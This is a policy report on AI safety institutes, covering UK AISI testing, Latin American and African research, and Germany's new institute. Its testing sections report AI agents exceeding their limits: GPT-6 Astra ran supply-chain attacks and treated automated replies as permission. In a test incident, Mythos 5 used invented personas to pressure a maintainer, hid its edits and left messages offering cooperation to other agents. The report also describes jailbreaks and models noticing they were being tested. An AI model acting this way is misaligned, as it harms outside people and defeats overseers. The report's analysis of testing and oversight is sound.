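Kore and Dhawan put India in their second wave of national institutes, but a university has been the more visible Indian partner in the regional alliances. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT-Madras, an engineering university, helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began at India's AI summit in February 2026. The network's 15 member organisations, from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere, plan to assess harms with the communities affected and share what they learn. An official from the government's IndiaAI programme spoke at the launch, but civil society groups run the network. It offers a way to compare similar failures in several countries, though there is little evidence so far to judge it by.

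In June 2026, a Brazilian researcher mapped the work on catastrophic risk in Latin America and found plenty of talent but few institutions to employ it. No university in the region had a permanent laboratory for technical safety research, and no government had a working safety institute or belonged to the International Network. The map covers Brazil better than Mexico, Central America or the Caribbean, so it may have missed smaller groups in those places.

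The largest community is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires. Its members have published on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on using debates between models to help humans supervise them. They have also made a toolkit for strengthening tests of dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. Much of this work came out of short hackathons and workshops. Frontier developers study the same topics, so a local organisation doesn't always develop research priorities specific to its region.

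MiJaBench is a better example of regional researchers adapting a method from abroad to a question of their own. Other researchers in Brazil have tested models on the country's university entrance, law and medical exams. Those tests measure ability, but they give safety researchers Portuguese material to use. The region still has no Spanish safety benchmark of similar size and no jailbreak test in an indigenous language.

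Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the most ambitious project, LatamGPT, an open model trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Its main purpose is to give Latin America a model of its own. The mapper found no systematic safety tests or red-teaming results for it, although owning the model makes such tests easier to run.

Not everyone in the region thinks local centres are the best use of effort. An adviser to newcomers in Chile says people there prefer local projects even when the case for them is weak, and that most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. This may be good career advice for someone who wants to study the inner workings of frontier models, but it is much less convincing for language testing, where a native speaker with local knowledge has an advantage that a job in London wouldn't improve.

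### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction takes attention, money and legitimacy away from people AI already harms. This worry is especially practical in a small country. If only ten people there can examine an AI system properly, and they spend the year testing for weapons knowledge, nobody is left to check the software that decides welfare claims.

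Many African researchers hold a milder version of this view. At the Hub's launch, Shock called existential risks important but said that election disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs had received far less attention. Others think safety is too narrow a goal. In CIPESA's *African Lawyers Must Move From Using AI to Shaping its Governance*, Lillian Nalwoga argues that African societies also need the power and resources to shape how AI is built and used. At a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, warned of systems that extract African data, concentrate the value elsewhere and leave the continent dependent.

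Those who want to work on both reply that ignoring a catastrophic risk wouldn't protect a country from it. A poor country might also have fewer hospitals, reserves and spare officials to cope. The two kinds of risk can also share a cause. If a safeguard fails in Guaraní, Guaraní speakers are less protected from abuse today, and an attacker anywhere can exploit the same gap with a translation tool.

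The two camps' concerns about power also overlap. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary. This could happen without any machine seizing control. Thigo's concern is narrower than this loss of influence by humanity as a whole, since it is about dependence on foreign companies, but a researcher could study both by asking which decisions a government can no longer make or reverse without its AI supplier.

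To prove displacement, critics would need to show that the money or staff would otherwise have gone to present harms. The little funding evidence available is mixed. In Latin America, the main funder of safety programmes has been the American foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants. Without those programmes, it might well have spent the money on catastrophic risk elsewhere rather than on present harms. In Cape Town, the British and Canadian governments' development programmes fund the Hub, and a major part of its early work is on harm to women and girls. There is no sign that catastrophic risk has displaced that work.

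Foreign money can still shape an agenda without displacing anyone. A centre that depends on one donor will struggle to refuse that donor's favourite topic and may close if the donor leaves. FTX's collapse led to cancelled outreach across Latin America. Regional centres that want to set their own priorities therefore need some money from their own governments or universities, even if foreign grants pay for most of the research.

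Staff time and ministers' attention are harder to share than money. A joint centre makes most sense for testing and incident reporting. A team that red-teams models in Portuguese can test for both hate speech and weapons advice, and one register can hold reports of both a faulty welfare system and an agent that exceeded its limits. But an economist studying lost call-centre jobs can't easily switch to interpretability, and electronic waste needs an environmental regulator. The centre could also publish how many staff hours go to each kind of risk, so that both sides can use the figures in their arguments.

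## Does outside testing change what developers release?

A regional centre may discover that a model gives dangerous help in Portuguese, but only the developer can repair a closed model. Every outside tester has this problem, so the value of testing depends on what developers do with the results. AISI's record is the best evidence, because it has tested frontier models since November 2023 and usually sees them before release. Developers have fixed at least some of the flaws it found, but there is much less evidence that its findings have delayed a release or changed the terms of one.

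### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the developer and the British government. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director, describes agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. The developer then gives AISI access to the model, sometimes before it is finished.

The testers turn off the developer's cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) when testing hacking ability, but leave them on when testing safeguards.

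Many hacking tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The testers give an AI agent a goal, such as finding protected data, and let it work on its own for many steps. They run the test repeatedly because the same agent can fail once and succeed the next time. Afterwards they search the transcripts, partly with software, to see how the agent got its result.

The transcripts matter because scores can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so an agent may fail a test only because it was given too little.

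AISI shares its findings with the developer. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), one of AISI's red teams got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Davies, the computer scientist who leads the team, said that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". Some results also become public, on AISI's website or in the developer's system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests.

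Testers often have little time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, records that AISI worked under time limits and could not complete one group of tests. Apollo Research had three days. Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

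### A ladder of evidence

Claims that testing "works" can mean very different things. It helps to sort them by how far the effect went:

1. The testers found a flaw or a dangerous ability.
2. The developer fixed the flaw or added a protection.
3. The developer changed a release, or a government changed a policy.
4. People avoided harm they would otherwise have suffered.

Each rung is harder to prove than the one below it. From the second rung upwards, proof also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the institute. Developers do a lot of their own testing. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years if run on one chip. It also brought in four private red-teaming companies. If one of these would have found the same flaw a week later, AISI's report made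 little difference.

A developer could estimate AISI's contribution by comparing lists of flaws. Suppose its own testers find 40, AISI independently finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company's testers caught half of what AISI found, which suggests that they catch about half of everything:

estimated total = 40 × 20 / 10 = 80 flaws

The two teams together found 50 different flaws, including 10 that AISI found and the company had missed, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total if both teams tend to find the easy flaws, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than the counts that institutes and developers usually publish.

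### Flaws that developers fixed

Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests with little adjustment. He says AISI's collaboration with developers led to "concrete mitigations". This is evidence for the second rung, but it comes from the institute's own director, who doesn't say how many of the flaws the companies fixed. He also doesn't name the models, so we can't tell from the figure what changed before a particular release, such as GPT-5's in August 2025.

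The number of flaws is a weak measure of risk by itself. In the same review, Beaumont mentions an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. One universal jailbreak for biological weapons advice could matter more than thousands of minor failures.

AISI had examined more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. The industry association techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, highlights the finding that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. This suggests that safeguards depend on how much effort a developer makes, which a tester may be able to influence, but it doesn't show that AISI has done so.

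The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's relationships with developers have helped to fix vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. It also warns that the trends report describes controlled tests and does not assess current real-world risks.

Some evidence suggests that fixes last. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retried known jailbreaks on it and found no material regressions. SecureBio ran its own test of biological safeguards and found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with Sol's 99 per cent. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from outsiders' reports and how much from OpenAI's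 own training.

Fixing known jailbreaks also doesn't stop people from finding new ones. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a few months later Davies's team got past OpenAI's safeguards in six hours. A fix mostly makes an attack slower and more expensive, which still helps if it stops people with little skill or patience.

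### Hacking ability and the response to Mythos

In April 2026 AISI published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The next two models were GPT-5.4, at 52.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6 per cent.

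AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of its ranges simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in two of ten attempts, and was the second model to complete the range. This shows that the attack is possible, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 6 to 51 per cent.

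Governments can learn from these results what they may soon have to defend against, but the scores don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI changed a release because of them.

Governments reacted to Mythos, but it's hard to separate AISI's influence from other causes. Germany decided to create an institute after public debate about the model, but Anthropic's own claims about Mythos were also prominent, so German ministers might have made the same decision without a British test. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use advanced models, a response that doesn't require the developer to change anything.

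### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of Astra came closer to a release decision. The institute wanted to know whether the model would attack outsiders while trying to pass a hacking test. AISI was especially interested in supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people rely on.

The testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the computers and people the agent meets, so Astra's actions had no effect on real systems. In each scenario, Astra had a difficult hacking task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access that somebody seemed to have left on by accident.

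According to the system card, Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. Clearer instructions took almost no effort and prevented most of the attacks, but the remaining rate would still mean four attacks in every thousand hard tasks.

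Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply.

Twenty-five days after the release, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compared the model with its predecessors. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is much higher than the one in the system card. This may be because AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out, but the two percentages shouldn't be treated as repeat measurements.

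The comparison appears to contradict OpenAI's system card, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives an agent a task it can't solve by permitted means, whereas AISI created that situation deliberately. OpenAI's figure is more informative for a customer who wants help with a website, and AISI's for a security company that gives agents hard hacking problems.

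The main weakness of the simulation is that Astra often suspected it was in one. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test is weak evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI acknowledges this, but adds that models in earlier incidents wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake does little to protect real people.

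OpenAI added protections to the release, including a monitor that can pause an agent's work, and planned to expand access to Astra's hacking abilities in stages. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's own investigation, in which Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating system, led it to rate the model's hacking ability as "critical". That rating triggered its strictest safeguards. The system card attributes the stricter controls on training and testing to the attack on Hugging Face. AISI may have added to the case for monitoring, but neither document credits it with a change to the release. Its clearest contribution was to show customers an unfavourable result on the day the model came out.

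### Advice to defenders in December

AISI's newest test has a better-documented effect. On 1 December 2026 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Earlier ranges had a planned route for the attacker, but this time the designers tried to build a secure network, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

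Both Astra models took control of the research network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra.

AISI lists several reasons why a real attack would be harder than the simulation. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection didn't work. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended. But the agents had no human help, and a skilled attacker working with the model might do better.

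In a post accompanying the results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He also said that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. This is the best example so far of an AISI test affecting government policy, because the advice responds directly to the result. The test didn't affect the original release of GPT-6 Astra almost three months earlier, and the value of the advice depends on how many organisations follow it.

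| Tests | Main result | Highest rung with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Dozens of vulnerabilities | Fixes, which AISI reports without details |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Safeguards don't always improve with capability | Finding |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Passed about 70 per cent of expert hacking tasks | Finding; AISI's part in later policy is unclear |
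| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Attacked outside targets in some simulated runs | Finding, published with the release |
| Both Astra models, December 2026 | Broke into Zero Energy in every completed run | Change in government advice |

None of these cases reaches the fourth rung, which is showing that a fix prevented harm. Someone would have to know that an attacker tried the old method, failed and didn't succeed in another way. Developers could supply part of this evidence by counting users who still try a jailbreak after the company has blocked it.

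The benefit may also be temporary. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may only have to wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. Those months still give defenders time to repair their systems, but only if someone warns them what attackers will soon be able to do.

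### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges that the institute ran in July. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with cyber classifiers off and internet access on. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, and in 1 of Sol's 35. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the count makes the behaviour look more varied than it was.

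In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

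The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

Some of the causes were mistakes in the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to avoid attacking or deceiving people online, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

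Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' new tools. AISI's disclosure makes that less likely, since the institute had no product to sell and had to admit its own mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day. Two days later Meta reported that one of its models had exploited an outside service during a test by the security company Irregular, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

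AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better checks that its tasks are solvable, and it planned an independent review by METR. In October it published an update on its new security measures and said some of the work remained. The misconfigured router in the December test shows how easily such errors recur, although the agents in that test were attacking a simulated network.

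Weeks later, AISI used what it had learned from the incident and similar cases to design the Astra scenarios, this time with no route to the real internet. The drawback of this safer method is that an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Testers will often have to choose between a realistic test that could hurt someone and a safe one whose results are harder to interpret.

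### The gap between finding a risk and acting on it

Two weeks before the incident, the Ada Lovelace Institute published an assessment of AISI, which MLex summarises in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute credits AISI with world-class technical capacity but says AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. Britain may therefore identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

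AISI's cases support this criticism. Davies can report a jailbreak, and the company can still release the model. Ritchie makes the same point in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, in reply to people who say that AISI makes further regulation unnecessary.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a dedicated British regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms appear. Compulsory access would mainly help with the first rung, because a developer couldn't keep its most worrying model from testers. The power to set conditions would affect the third rung. For example, a regulator could have made OpenAI wait for AISI's follow-up experiments on Astra, or give customers clearer instructions about limiting what an agent may do.

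To use such powers well, the regulator would need to decide what result is bad enough to reject a model. Astra's rate of outside attacks was 12 per cent with one set of instructions and 0.4 per cent with another. Under a 1 per cent limit, the same model would pass or fail depending on how the tester wrote the instructions. The regulator would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the limit, and revise both as models changed.

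British powers also apply only within Britain. A developer that disliked a condition could release its model only in other countries. That would protect British users from some misuse, but it wouldn't protect British companies from an attacker abroad using the model. The regulator would have more influence if other large markets adopted similar conditions.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements have given AISI a lot of access so far. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Paul Sandle of Reuters in the summer of 2026 that the institute had seen almost every frontier model before release. Developers also let it turn off filters that protect the public version. A company might give less access if the same staff could use what they found to block a product. CFG had this concern about the EU AI Office.

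Voluntary access is also quick to arrange. AISI can change its tests when a new danger appears, as it did with Astra, while a law may take years to pass and then require the wrong test. If a developer trusts the institute, its engineers can discuss an unfinished fix with the testers without first asking a lawyer what they can say.

However, companies may give AISI access readily because its findings have few consequences. If AISI's reports started to delay profitable releases, companies would have a reason to send models later, shorten the testing period or withhold information that testers need. Nobody can tell from the present record whether companies would keep cooperating after a serious disagreement.

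Separating enforcement from research, as CFG suggested for the EU, might preserve some of the trust. But developers would know that anything they told AISI might reach the regulator, so the two bodies would need clear rules about what they share.

The government raised a different objection to new powers in July 2025, when an MP asked whether AISI would get them. Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A health regulator understands hospitals better than a general AI regulator would, but it has no authority over agents that a developer is still testing.

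Since then the government has been more open to changing the law. Narayan told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if that seemed the right way to protect Britain's insight into frontier development. As of August 2026 it had not announced compulsory testing before release.

### Two other ways to compel developers

A government with legal power can quickly change what a developer offers, as the United States did in June 2026. The Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before making its two most advanced models available to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The University of Surrey notes that users in allied countries lost access without warning until the controls ended on 1 July.

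The order went much further than anything AISI has achieved, but it's a poor model for safety testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over whether a reported jailbreak was a serious security flaw. The order came three days after Anthropic launched one of the models, and it distinguished between users by nationality. A better system would let the developer see and challenge the evidence before release, and match the restriction to the danger.

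Illinois has chosen an audit law instead. Such a law can make outside examination a legal duty without the state building its own testing laboratory. This could suit a government that lacks technical staff, and several auditors could work at once. But legislators have to specify who chooses and pays the auditor and what happens after a bad result. If the only consequence is a published report, the audit's findings are no more binding than AISI's advice.

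Any compulsory system would give more outsiders access to unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), also from RUSI, weighs different kinds of access against the security risks they create. A regulator could require testers to prove they can contain an agent before they receive a dangerous model, though AISI, which is better equipped than most, would probably have failed such a check in July 2026.

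## Can a country without a frontier developer run a useful institute?

AISI tests American models in London under voluntary agreements, so an institute can do this work on models built abroad. But Britain started early, spent heavily and had a prime minister who personally asked the companies for access. A government that founds an institute now also needs access to models, skilled staff, money and a mandate that survives a change of government. Germany has Europe's largest economy but no frontier developer, and its new institute has yet to secure any of these four.

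### What Germany has settled so far

Germany's institute, AISI Deutschland, opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Two agencies host it. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers "security", protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency covers "safety", which concerns unintended faults, such as a self-driving car detecting an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour.

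This division suits ordinary AI products better than frontier models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim had a security problem, but the cause was behaviour that OpenAI hadn't intended, so both agencies would have had reason to take the case. People also use "safety" to mean very different things. Newswav's June report *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* explained it as making sure that models don't become dangerous for humanity, which an expert on missed tumours may know little about.

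The government's plans for the institute have grown since June. Pralle and colleagues report that it is now also meant to assess the opportunities AI brings, strengthen the country's resilience, and pass security findings to business and civil society.

Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a much narrower institute. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) limits the work to frontier models and four threats: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want to include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing, as Wählisch recounts. One of them, Kevin Baum, wants a "roof with interfaces" to existing authorities, industry and science,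 according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*

The right scope for an institute depends partly on whether it has early access to frontier models. With that access, a narrow institute would have plenty to do. Without it, a narrow institute would have to work on older or open-weight models, while a broader one could still examine the AI products that German hospitals and employers already use.

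Pralle and colleagues think the institute should also look beyond general-purpose models to specialised ones, such as genome-trained models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This is sensible for a body concerned with national security, though each new kind of model requires different specialists.

The location caused a more public fight. Saarbrücken, Munich, Darmstadt and Dresden all had supporters, and the Saarland's premier offered to cover the institute's rent for a time. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) reports that Berlin probably won partly because it is close to the federal government. Pralle and colleagues agree with the choice, since the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice and may discuss classified material with them. But the decision covers only the first phase, and experienced researchers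 may hesitate to move to Berlin for an institute that could leave a few years later.

In late October the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). On 13 November parliament debated a motion from the opposition Greens to turn the institute into a capable, independent testing body, and sent the motion to committee (Bundestag, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2026). More than five months after the June decision, Germany's institute has a name, an address and two host agencies, but most of the choices that will determine its usefulness are still open.

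### Getting access to closed models

Other European governments were far behind Britain in getting access to Claude Mythos. AISI published its tests of the model in April 2026, while the German government initially had no access. The EU was also trying to get access to frontier models so that it could test them for cybersecurity risks. In June The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was set to receive Mythos. The Decoder asked ENISA repeatedly over several days, but the agency couldn't comment, and there was no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI.

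Germany had made little more progress by late October, six months after AISI published its results. The BSI, the agency responsible for the security half of Germany's institute, was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises government answers to parliament.

Bitkom attributes Britain's success to AISI's research, which it says is good enough to help developers, so they share unreleased models out of self-interest. The jailbreaks that AISI reports to OpenAI and Anthropic support this explanation. But Sunak obtained his promises of access in 2023, before the taskforce had a research record. Britain probably first gained access because of political attention, and may have kept it because AISI's work was good.

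A latecomer has to offer the developers something too. A post about Australia's plans on the personal blog hey.paris argues that a "willingness to participate" isn't enough and that the country needs a speciality, such as testing methods for countries that import their AI. Germany, for instance, could offer expertise in industrial control systems if its engineers can find faults that AISI would miss.

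Japan has shown that a country without a frontier developer can at least get an agreement. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute in October 2025, the same month it opened an office in Tokyo. A company that wants to do business in a large market has a reason to be on good terms with its government. But an agreement to cooperate on evaluation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before its release.

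Germany has made access harder by housing half of its institute inside a regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The agency coordinates enforcement of the EU's AI Act in Germany and supervises product sectors that had no regulator before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It can't fine developers under the Act's special rules for general-purpose models, but in some circumstances it can ask the European Commission to use its own powers. Pralle and colleagues think a developer might therefore worry that something it told the institute in confidence would end up in a Commission investigation. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, without details about particular developers.

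Wählisch worries that no authority would have to act on a serious finding, a concern the Ada Lovelace Institute also has about AISI. Companies could also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found. He wants Germany to decide in advance who can demand a correction and when to tell the public.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a clear rule could address much of each. The institute could keep ordinary results confidential but have to report any finding above a published level of danger, such as that a model can reliably break into a well-defended network. Developers would know the terms before they shared a model. Some would still refuse, and those with the most worrying models would have the strongest reason to do so.

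Even a willing developer can't always promise access, as the American licensing order of June 2026 showed. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* reports that a German task force now wants to secure access to leading models and strengthen European alternatives, mainly by working more closely with France and Canada. Neither country has a frontier developer, so working with them is more likely to strengthen the alternatives than to secure access to American models.

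### Hiring people and paying them

Bitkom thinks the first appointment matters most. A technical director with an international reputation could attract a strong founding team, which would then attract others. The British taskforce recruited leading researchers in its first eleven weeks, and the prime minister personally helped persuade some of them.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants "top expertise from world-class experts", but federal rules generally bar a federally funded body from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. Developers can pay far more, and the gap may be growing. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

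They prefer a GmbH, a limited company, owned entirely by the federal government. Germany already has a model in SPRIND, an agency that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to exceed the usual pay limits when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over up to 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into later years. With a budget of €75 million, the same rule would let the institute keep up to €22.5 million for sudden needs, such as extra computing power to test an unexpected model.

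SPRIND has these freedoms because parliament passed a law. Being a company would not have been enough. Bitkom therefore proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that parliament then pass a law to allow higher pay and, later, access to classified material. Until that law passes, the new director would have to recruit under something close to the old restrictions. It would make sense to draft the law first, or at least to agree on its contents before looking for a director.

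Higher pay would help attract people, but Bitkom expects the mission, the freedom to work quickly and the quality of the research to matter more. The present arrangement is weak on these points, since a researcher who joined today would work in a small operation inside two large authorities, with no settled budget and no guarantee of unreleased models to study.

Other countries have also relied on existing organisations. South Korea put its institute inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research body. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is at a university, and France coordinates its work through several public bodies without creating a new legal entity. These arrangements save time because the host already has offices, computers and some suitable staff, but they also tie the institute to the host's pay scales and working practices. Canada pays for part of its research through CIFAR, which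 funds academics, so it can draw on people who would not take a civil service job. That works well for alignment research but less well for testing a model that is about to be released.

### What different budgets can buy

The table shows the available budget figures converted to euros. The budget and staff entries for the American, Canadian, South Korean and Singaporean bodies date from when those bodies were founded or first funded, so they may be out of date. A dash means that a figure is missing, not that it is zero.

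| Institute | Budget | Staff | Access to closed models | Testing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | About €76m a year, plus €138m announced in October 2026 | Over 250 | Voluntary agreements, including with Anthropic and OpenAI | More than 30 models by December 2025; many published results |
| US: CAISI | Up to about €9m (2024) | — | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI | Tests frontier models, some jointly with AISI |
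| Germany | Undecided; proposals of €60m to €75m a year | Undecided; uses two agencies | BSI in contact with Anthropic | No test of Mythos by late October 2026 |
| Canada | About €7m a year (C$50m over five years) | — | — | — |
| South Korea | — | About 30 planned in 2024 | — | — |
| Japan | — | — | Memorandum with Anthropic | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| Singapore | About €34m in total (2022 grant) | — | — | Had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024 |
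| France | — | Drawn from existing bodies | — | Develops new evaluations |
| Australia | About €17m in total (A$29.9m) | — | — | — |

The gaps make it impossible to rank the smaller institutes by results per euro. Budgets can also understate an institute's resources. AISI has priority access to government computing on top of its €76 million, and an institute inside a larger agency may use staff and equipment that appear in another organisation's accounts.

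AISI's figures still give a rough idea of what an institute costs:

€76 million / 250 staff ≈ €304,000 per person per year

That covers salaries, computing, buildings and the institute's other expenses. At the same cost per person, Canada's annual budget would support a little over 20 people. Australia's whole commitment would pay for about 55 people for one year, or 14 for four years. According to hey.paris, the Australian institute's job advertisements covered weapons, hacking, loss of control, influence operations and wider social risks. Fourteen people could follow all five subjects and advise ministers on them, but they couldn't run a serious testing programme in each.

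A small institute doesn't need to match AISI's total staff, though. In the September 2025 count of the field, AISI had at most about 50 technical safety staff. That team may have grown since, but the figure suggests a few dozen researchers can produce influential work if others handle administration, security and policy.

A new institute can also reuse other people's tools. AISI has published Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which comes with more than 100 ready-made tests. The institute could have basic results within weeks of hiring its first engineers, and then spend its money on tests that nobody else has written.

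Britain is meanwhile moving further ahead. In its October budget the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give the number of years the £120 million covers. It would raise AISI's present budget of £66 million a year by 45 per cent if spread over four years, or nearly triple that budget if spent in one.

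Bitkom wants Germany to provide at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year afterwards, with the money released only as the institute recruits outstanding people. This would stop a ministry from filling posts with whoever is available, but it could also delay recruitment, because good candidates will want to know that there is money for their teams.

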